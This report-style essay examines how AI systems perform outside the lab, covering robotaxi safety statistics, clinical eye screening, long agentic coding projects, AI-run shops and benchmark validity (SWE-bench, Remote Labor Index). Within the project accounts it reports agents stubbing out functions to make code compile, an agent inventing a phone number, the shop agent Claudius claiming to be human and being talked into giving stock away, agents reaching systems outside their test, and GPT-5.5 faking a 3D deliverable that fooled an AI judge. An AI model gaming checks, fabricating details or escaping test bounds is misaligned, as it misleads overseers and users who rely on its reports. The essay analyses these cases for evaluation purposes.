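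Some rare failures appear only when an ordinary problem affects many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to remote staff to confirm it was safe to proceed. So many cars sent requests that the answers came late, and stopped taxis blocked junctions.

Simulation can supply rare events, but a simulator with a fixed list of them misses any that aren't on the list, just as a test set does. In *TeraSim* (2025), dangerous situations instead arise from the simulated traffic as a whole. *TeraSim* tested the planning component of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, and gave the program perfect information about its surroundings. The program crashed about once every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate used for comparison. The simulated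 crash rate depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones, so the test is better for finding faults than for predicting crashes on a particular road.

### Driverless taxis in 2026

Waymo is now a large robotaxi service. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reported that it was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) used the state regulator's data to count 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day. Nationally, Waymo provided 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, ten times as many as in May 2024, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. A year at that pace would be about 0.2% of the 13.5 billion trips, including deliveries, that Uber completed in 2025.

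*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is the largest peer-reviewed study of how Waymo's crash rates compare with those of human drivers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. According to Waymo's summary of the paper, its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

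Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% less common. The company calculated these totals itself, but it publishes the data so others can repeat the work.

The IIHS separately analyzed about 50 million miles driven up to December 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports a 68% reduction in crashes that a person would typically report to the police. The results varied by city. Carrier Management (2026) lists crash rates 76% lower than those of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher, but the sample was small. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The Waymo and IIHS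 analyses cover different kinds of crash and different periods, so they do not contradict each other, but a single percentage cannot describe how safe these cars are.

Insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports, show a similar advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers. The paper gives a reduction of 90% against drivers of the newest cars, so the advantage is unlikely to come mainly from comparing new taxis with old private cars.

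Empty taxis lower the injury figures because they have nobody inside to hurt. Hubbard reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined crashes involving several companies' automated cars. Someone was hurt in 28% of the crashes of driverless cars, compared with 66% of the crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% when the driverless car had people inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. These percentages measure how often a crash hurts someone, not how often the cars crash. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and its airbags work whether or not the car is empty.

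Ten years after the RAND report, Waymo acknowledges that it has still driven too few miles to compare its death rate with that of human drivers. Its 271.3 million miles are just short of RAND's 275 million, and they were not free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. RAND's benchmark also covers every kind of US road, while Waymo's comparison covers only city streets.

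The cars also work under restrictions. They drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and they can request help from remote staff. The cities in the safety comparison get almost no snow, but Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September 2026, gets a good deal of it. McCarthy's objection that the automatic landing system relied on a straight and empty runway applies much less strongly here, because Waymo chooses the cities but its cars must handle whatever is on the streets.

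### Eye screening in Thailand

A medical program can fail outside the laboratory even if it is still good at the task researchers tested. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness, and doctors can detect it from photographs. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retina specialists. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested Google's program on 25,326 photographs from the Thai screening programme. The program detected 97% of the cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for human graders, and correctly cleared 96% of the others, compared with 98% for the graders. The test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade.

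Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed eleven Thai clinics using the program. Previously, a nurse assessed each photograph and sent it to an eye specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The program could answer within minutes, but in the first six months it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to assess.

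Most of the reasons lay in the clinics. Pupils open wider in the dark, which makes the back of the eye easier to photograph, but only two of the eleven clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken. Google's developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid wrong answers, and the program rejected some photographs that nurses thought they could read themselves. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work even if their eyes were healthy. Slow internet connections also caused delays. At one clinic the connection failed for two hours, and staff screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

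In *From Proof of Concept to Production*, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng took the study as evidence that the technology was not yet working well in practice, and urged the field to get better at turning proofs of concept into production systems. The classifier itself was still accurate. In a later study of 7,651 Thai patients, with specialists checking every image, it was right about sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time. The laboratory test had measured the accuracy of the program's answers, but the clinics also needed good photographs, a working connection and a sensible plan for patients who got no answer.

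### The forecast about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's creators, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

US demand for radiologists has risen since then. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and the Mayo Clinic had about 400 radiologists that year, 55% more than in 2016. AI is also common in the field. About three quarters of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled medical devices that the US regulator had listed by mid-2025 were for radiology. In a 2024 survey of members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% of respondents used AI, up from 20% in 2018.

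Most of these programs look for one or a few conditions, but a radiologist has to notice anything important in a scan. Radiologists also choose examinations, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. When scans become quicker to read, hospitals may order more of them.

Hinton was partly right about reading images. A Swedish trial with about 80,000 women reported in 2023 that AI support cut the work of reading breast X-rays by 44%, with slightly more cancers found. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. His mistake was to infer the future of radiologists from a program's likely success at one of their tasks.

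### Readiness levels

Technology readiness levels are a scale engineers use for the stages between an idea and a dependable product. NASA developed the scale in the 1970s, originally to judge whether a component was ready for a space mission, and it now has nine levels. It can also describe self-driving cars, although the placements here are approximate.

| Level | NASA's meaning | Self-driving cars |
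|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principles | Early work on finding a road in a camera image |
| 4 | Components work together in a laboratory | Sensors and steering software on a test bench |
| 6 | A prototype works in a relevant environment | The desert race of 2005 |
| 7 | A prototype works in the operating environment | The ride in Austin in 2015 |
| 9 | The complete system has proved itself in routine operation | Waymo's service in Phoenix after 2020 |

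A system's level depends on the setting. Waymo may be at level 9 in Phoenix but at a lower level on a snowy mountain road.

Alexander Lavin and colleagues adapted the scale for programs that learn from data in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (2022). Such a program can get worse without any change to its code, because the data change, as happened with ECMWF's weather model. Lavin and colleagues therefore require teams to document the data and their known limits at each level, and to keep monitoring a system after release. They also expect teams to return to earlier levels, since a fault in use may require new data or even a redesigned method.

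### How quickly inventions spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a finished product takes time to change society. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations take up the products and change how they work. They argue that diffusion is slow because companies have to reorganise, workers have to learn new skills, and regulators require evidence where mistakes can be fatal.

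Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Early factories gained little by replacing one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came almost forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades for similar reasons. The Thai clinics fit this account, since they needed new rooms and new referral rules as well as a program.

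The argument against expecting such long delays for all AI is that most software has none of the physical obstacles. A taxi company has to buy cars and a hospital has to fit a program into patient care, but a chatbot runs on phones and computers that people already own. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users within three years of its release. People can try a chatbot without waiting for their employer, and its developer can improve it for everyone overnight. Institutions can also move quickly when a program fits into a service they already run. ECMWF began issuing its own AI forecasts about two years after the first competitive models appeared. Even driverless taxis spread quickly once they worked, with weekly rides growing tenfold in less than two years.

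Narayanan and Kapoor reply that wide use can still be shallow, since a person who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user. Electricity is a poor guide to how long a particular program will take to become a working product. A better guide is how much harm a mistake would do and how hard it is to check for one. If an AI agent completes a programming task only 37% of the time, a programmer who can test the result in a minute may still save time by using it. But the agent is of little use if checking its work takes as long as doing the task.

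## When did language models begin to complete whole pieces of work?

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word fragment. In 2021 a good model could write a function of a few lines, but its first attempt usually failed. In May 2026 agents built on a language model translated a program of more than half a million lines into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. This was practical largely because the program already had tests that could check the new version automatically.

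### From answers to functions

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could answer questions, translate sentences and continue a pattern from a few examples. Each reply was self-contained, and the user had to decide what to do with it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), by Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether a model could write code that worked. The team wrote 164 small programming problems by hand and named the set HumanEval. Each problem gave a function's name and a short description of what it should do, such as add 1 to every number in a list. The model wrote the function, and a program then ran it on an average of 7.7 tests. Some earlier benchmarks had compared the model's code with a reference solution, which penalises correct programs that are written differently.

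GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems. Codex, a similar model with further training on public code, solved 28.8% at the first attempt. GPT-4 solved 67% in 2023, and by the middle of 2024 the best models were above 90%, so HumanEval no longer distinguished between them. A high score showed that a model could write a short function from a clear description. A programmer still had to decide which functions the program needed, fit them together and find the bugs. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tested models on the larger task of making a repair in an existing program.

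### Tools, training and scaffolds

A language model only produces text. To give it tools, a developer writes a program, called a scaffold, that runs the commands in the model's output and adds the results to the model's next input. If a command runs a test and the test fails, the model receives the error message and can try again. It can therefore make several mistakes and still finish a function that it would otherwise have to write correctly in one pass.

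Most of the text that models learn from shows finished work and leaves out the failed attempts behind it. Reinforcement learning can supply the missing practice if a program can check the outcome. OpenAI used it to train o1, which it released in September 2024, but published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in a paper on its model R1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward *r*, which in the simplest case is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to

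(*r* − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore needs problems that the model already solves sometimes.

DeepSeek's experimental version, R1-Zero, learned this way without worked solutions. During training, its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Developers can train agents similarly by letting them issue many commands and rewarding the final result. Kapoor and colleagues observe that such training increasingly resembles benchmarking, and that some software runs both agent benchmarks and training.

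Long projects raise another problem, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once and several days of work produce far more. One solution is to restart the model repeatedly and have it keep notes in files. Carlini describes a simple scaffold of this kind in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Whenever a session ends, a loop starts a new one, which has no memory of earlier sessions but reads the progress files they left. Several agents can share the work. Each claims a task by creating a small text file, and if two claim the same task, the software that stores the code makes the later one choose again.

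### Four projects

Developers and researchers have published detailed accounts of several long projects. The four below differ in how easily anyone could check the work.

| Project | Time | Cost | Human help | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | One researcher built the scaffold and the tests | It compiles Linux, with some help from an existing compiler |
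| Translation of Bun | 11 days | About $165,000 at list prices | One engineer supervised | The new version is in use, after repairs to 19 known faults |
| iPhone app | 45 minutes of work, 10 days of waiting | About $1,000 | Five interventions, one of them avoidable | Apple approved an app with visible defects |
| Office shop | Many months | Not disclosed | People stocked shelves, approved purchases and corrected bad decisions | Early losses, then mostly profitable weeks |

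Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler without internet access. He specified the general design and left the details to them. He put most of his effort into the tests, which he thought had to be almost perfect because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added a check that blocked such changes.

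At first each agent could work on a different failing test. This stopped working when they had to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because that was one enormous task. All the agents hit the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved the problem with GCC, an established C compiler. A test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to be in that selection, and the program could narrow it down further. This let each agent look for a different bug.

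The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It can build Linux for three families of processor and passes 99% of most compiler test suites. However, it still needs GCC for one part of the start-up code on PC processors, because its own version was more than 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it compiles are less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC has every optimisation switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but only partly succeeded, because fixes often broke something else.

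Opinions of the result depended on what people compared it with. Kapoor and colleagues report that enthusiasts saw months of expert work done in days, while critics compared the code with what a competent compiler engineer would produce. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler software, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

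Bun is a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that he wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had caused problems in Bun. He estimated that doing this by hand would take three engineers about a year, and says he would never have started it that way. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner works there, so his account of Anthropic's model is not independent.

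Sumner spent about three hours with an early version of Claude Fable 5 working out how to translate each common pattern, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a piece of code, two others searched the result for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewers received only the changed code, without the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

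The translation itself took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of the new code worked yet. The agents then worked through the compiler's roughly 16,000 error messages, and after that the failing tests. Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. In two days the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version when every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted.

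For most of the 11 days, Sumner monitored the runs and changed the instructions when he found a problem. Early on, the agents disrupted each other's unfinished work with version-control commands, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for code that compiled, and the agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

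The tests missed at least 19 new faults. In one case the agents had left a temporary value in the code, which cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. Another fault affected only the version released to users, because a Rust command that looks like its Zig counterpart does nothing in that version. Sumner reports that his team has corrected all 19. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the new Bun since June 2026. Willison (2026) confirmed this independently by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside the installed program.

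In an experiment by Kapoor and colleagues, an AI agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app for the iPhone and submit it to the App Store with the required paperwork. Apple approved it ten days later. The researchers had spent about eight hours setting up the computer and accounts, and had also done two trial runs.

People intervened five times. Four interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' own approval step or a scaffold crash. The other happened because the agent could not find login details it had received earlier. Writing and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest of the $1,000 went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, the agent changed its method without prompting, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3.

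The agent made up a telephone number when it filled in Apple's form. The researchers found this only when they read the record of the run. They had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged it to invent a number instead of asking for one. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has formatting errors. Apple's approval shows that the agent can get an app through the process, but is weak evidence that the app is good. Apple raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would deal with a rejection.

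In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. In the first phase it used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money, and Anthropic concluded that the company "would not hire Claudius". At one point the agent claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

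Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The stock list showed what each item had cost, and Claudius could take payment before ordering. The instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the results don't show how much each contributed, although Anthropic thought the required checks were among the most useful changes.

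A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic noted that both agents used the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. The agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that US law forbids such contracts. Anthropic also lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who manipulated it into giving away its whole stock.

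In 2026 Andon Labs opened a proper shop in San Francisco. A Claude-based agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, and two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few staff for busy weekends, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which put the early loss at about $13,000. In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder. The shop was still losing money in September, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Andon Labs says it opened the shop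 to find out what such agents can and cannot do, so a loss does not make the experiment a failure. Luna could do many of a manager's tasks but did not run the shop at a profit.

### Unsolved questions

Compilers existed before Carlini's agents wrote one, and the new version of Bun had to match the old one. Research problems are a harder test because nobody has the answer. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, and Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, keeps a public list. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems that the list marked as open. Bloom replied that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers, which was useful, but had not produced new proofs. In January 2026 AI systems did prove a problem on the list, number 728, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had worked more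 or less autonomously.

The research organisation Epoch AI uses a fixed set of 68 unsolved Erdős problems. It counts the problems a model solves on a fixed budget separately from those solved across all attempts. The fixed budget allows a fair comparison between models. The total across all attempts can only rise, because a solved problem stays counted however many attempts failed first. This total therefore indicates what is possible, not how often a model succeeds.

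In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work that can't be checked as strictly as a mathematical proof. They took the questions from unpublished AI research so that the agents could not look up the answers. In both cases, the agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents had become better at building and running experiments than at producing research that experts accept.

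### Why checkable work came first

Automatic checks help at every stage. During training, they let a computer give millions of rewards without a human judge. While an agent works, it can learn from a failed test that something is wrong, and often where. Afterward, tests let a person accept code that nobody could read in full, such as the million lines that Sumner added to Bun.

Checks also let a developer turn many unreliable attempts into one good result. If a model writes *n* programs and *c* of them pass the tests, the chance that a random selection of *k* includes at least one that passes is

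1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. If 20 of 200 programs pass, a single choice works 10% of the time, but a selection of ten contains a working program about 66% of the time. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on HumanEval with an improved version of Codex. It solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt. With 100 attempts, at least one was right on 77.5% of the problems. But when the researchers picked the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, without running the tests, the figure was only 44.5%. Much of the gain therefore depended on having a reliable way to recognise the right answer.

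Software has advantages besides being easy to check. Models can learn from an enormous amount of public code, an agent can practise on a copy without harming anyone, and a programmer can undo most mistakes. AI companies also employ many programmers and sell to many more, so they had good reason to work on code first. It is therefore hard to say how much of the progress was due to checking alone. Mathematics offers a partial comparison, because its answers are also easy to check but it has far fewer commercial customers. Models improved quickly there too.

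The shop had nothing like a test suite. A low price may be a mistake or a sensible way to win a customer, and the result may not be clear for weeks. Some customers were also trying to deceive the agent. Several of the improvements in the second phase worked by making decisions easier to check, for instance by showing an item's cost beside its price.

### Dating the change

In 2021, Codex could write a function, but a programmer had to supply everything around it, so models were not yet completing whole pieces of work. The release of o1 in 2024 is a more plausible cause of the change, because it brought reinforcement learning on checkable problems into a product. Programming agents became common in 2025, but Carlini writes that these products still assumed that a person would set a task, wait seconds or minutes, and then give the next instruction.

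Carlini's tests of successive models on the same compiler project provide the best evidence for a narrower date. Earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6, from February 2026, produced the one that built Linux. Carlini wrote that he had not expected this to be possible so early in 2026. The comparison covers one company's models on one project, and Carlini improved his tests and scaffold as he went.

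A small gain in reliability per step can make a long task far more likely to succeed, so agents can suddenly begin to finish long tasks even if the models improve gradually. METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, had been rising for years before these projects.

For software with thorough tests, it is therefore reasonable to date the ability to complete whole pieces of work to the winter of 2025–26, and its use in a widely used product to the middle of 2026, when Claude Code switched to the new Bun. Also in 2026, several AI laboratories reported that agents under test had reached real computer systems outside the test, so the ability being tested had effects in the real world. The evidence up to September 2026 does not support a date for open-ended research or for running a shop.

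## How well do benchmark scores predict results in real work?

Projects like the translation of Bun are too expensive and too different from each other to be used for comparing models, so developers and buyers rely mostly on benchmark scores. A model's scores can differ widely even on two benchmarks that appear to measure much the same thing. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in 2026, scored 84.9% on GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks, according to Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. It scored 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Both figures are the share of tasks on which the model's work was at least as good as a professional's.

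Such gaps are easiest to study in software, because researchers have compared SWE-bench's automatic verdicts with the opinions of people who maintain the code.

### From a bug report to a test

To build SWE-bench, a group centred on Princeton University started with about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 open-source Python projects. The group kept accepted changes that resolved a reported issue and altered the project's tests. It then ran those tests on the code before and after each change, and dropped any change that didn't make at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 problems.

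Suppose a user reports that a calendar function crashes on 29 February. A programmer fixes it and adds a test for that date. In the benchmark, the agent receives the report and the old code, and has to produce a patch, which is a list of lines to change. A program applies the patch and runs the programmer's new test, which the agent has not seen, along with older tests to check that the patch has not broken anything they cover. The agent gets credit only if all these tests pass.

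The best model in the original 2023 SWE-bench paper solved about 2% of the problems. Some of the problems were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software developers screen them and released 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33% of this set that summer, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 81% in November 2025.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because an audit had found flaws in the benchmark. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Some tests required details of the original fix that were missing from the issue description. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, since the issues and their fixes are public.

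About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, are faulty, so an excellent programmer who had never seen the original repairs might score only about 84%. A model that has memorized those repairs can pass the faulty problems by reproducing the details the tests require. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, according to Mint. A further audit led OpenAI to withdraw its support for that benchmark too.

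### What maintainers would accept

A patch can pass a fair test and still be badly written, ignore the project's conventions or break something that no test covers. In March 2026 METR published a study of how often maintainers would reject patches that had passed. Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these patches, 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed.

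The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, but without knowing who had written them. For comparison, METR included 47 of the original human repairs, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Since they rejected about a third of the human repairs, they presumably rejected some good AI patches too, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

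Averaged over the models, the acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. The two gaps together imply an average test score of about 57.6% and a raw acceptance rate of about 22.7%:

57.6 − 22.7 = 34.9

57.6 − 22.7 / 0.68 = 57.6 − 33.4 = 24.2

On these averages, maintainers would refuse 61% of the patches that passed the tests, or 42% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the share as roughly half.

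The size of the gap depends on a baseline of only 47 human repairs. Chance could move the 68% by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's error margins do not account for this. A baseline of 55% would reduce the gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would increase it to about 30. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old repairs and judged them more leniently, which would make the baseline too high and the true gap smaller.

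Some patches passed the tests without fixing the reported problem, while others worked but were too untidy to accept. As a result, the benchmark score exaggerated the improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The number of patches that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would accept hardly changed. For many problems, the patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The score also reflected little of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had just three more passing patches but wrote noticeably better code.

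METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. But METR also relaxed one usual requirement by telling the maintainers not to insist on new tests. Acceptance appeared to rise 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this finding is weak. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

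METR also looked for the opposite error, in which the tests reject a good patch, and found it on only 1 of the 27 issues it checked. This result is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while METR counted cases in which they had done so. An unfair test doesn't lower a model's score if the model's patch is wrong anyway.

### The Remote Labor Index

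Most freelance work has no automated tests. To measure it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 finished projects, mainly by paying freelancers on the website Upwork for samples of their past work. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was a 3D model and five animations of a pair of earbuds, and another was a new arrangement of "Singing in the Rain". The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on each project, though half of the projects took 11.5 hours or less. The projects cost about $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each.

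Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as fulfilling the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the majority answers yes. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but an AI design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they accept the right projects. Nearly all the work was bad, and two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of it would agree 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex.

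In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Those six were worth $1,720 together, or about $287 each, less than half the average price of all the projects. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered a video that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. The successful projects mostly involved sound editing, images, reports and interactive charts.

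By July 2026, the highest completion rate for the freelance projects was 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Some articles give 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. The 16.1% figure matches 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% matches 38 out of 240. If Fable 5 had 35 successes and failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%.

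The rise from 6 to 38 successes in 240 projects is too large to be explained by chance. Six successes are consistent with a true success rate of about 1% to 5%, and 38 with a rate of about 12% to 21%. Smaller differences on the leaderboard are less certain. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which led before the July results, succeeded on 4.17% of projects, which is only four more projects than Manus.

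Better test conditions could explain part of the improvement. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives their budget as $30. By July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. They also ran in the same programming tools that developers use. A second agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the second accepted it or the budget ran out.

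Two comparisons help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the test conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time limit and more software, yet its rate was 3.75%, so those changes alone probably had little effect. Among the July models, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both ran in Claude Code with the same kind of critic, and their rates were 8.3% and 15.8%. Fable 5 had a larger budget, but mainly because it costs more per word, so most of the difference in rates probably comes from the model. Results for Manus or GPT-5 under the July conditions would show how much the critic and the new tools added, but nobody has published any.

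The automation rate also leaves out the cost of failed attempts. If every Fable 5 run reached its $150 limit, each success would cost about $950, more than the average price of hiring a person. Many runs cost less, and a client could choose the kinds of projects that the model does well. But someone still has to inspect the work to find the sixth that is good enough.

### When an AI does the judging

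Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace the evaluators with an AI agent. The agent opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched the human rate. They then used the agent to evaluate two new models.

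| Work by | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

One of GPT-5.5's deliverables suggests why the judge was too generous. The client wanted a picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen model, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. Anyone who opened the 3D file would notice, but the judge, like the agents it grades, is poor at operating 3D software.

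The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a correlation of 0.90. This was similar to the rebuilt ImageNet test, where scores changed but the ranking mostly stayed the same. For forecasting, the judge's failure on the newest models matters more. The researchers had corrected the judge using past results, and the correction stopped working as soon as the models improved. For the same reason, an analyst who multiplies a new model's SWE-bench score by the share of older patches that maintainers accepted could get an estimate that is too high or too low.

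Human judges are not a perfect standard either. On a sample of GDPval tasks, experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them about five percentage points less often.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

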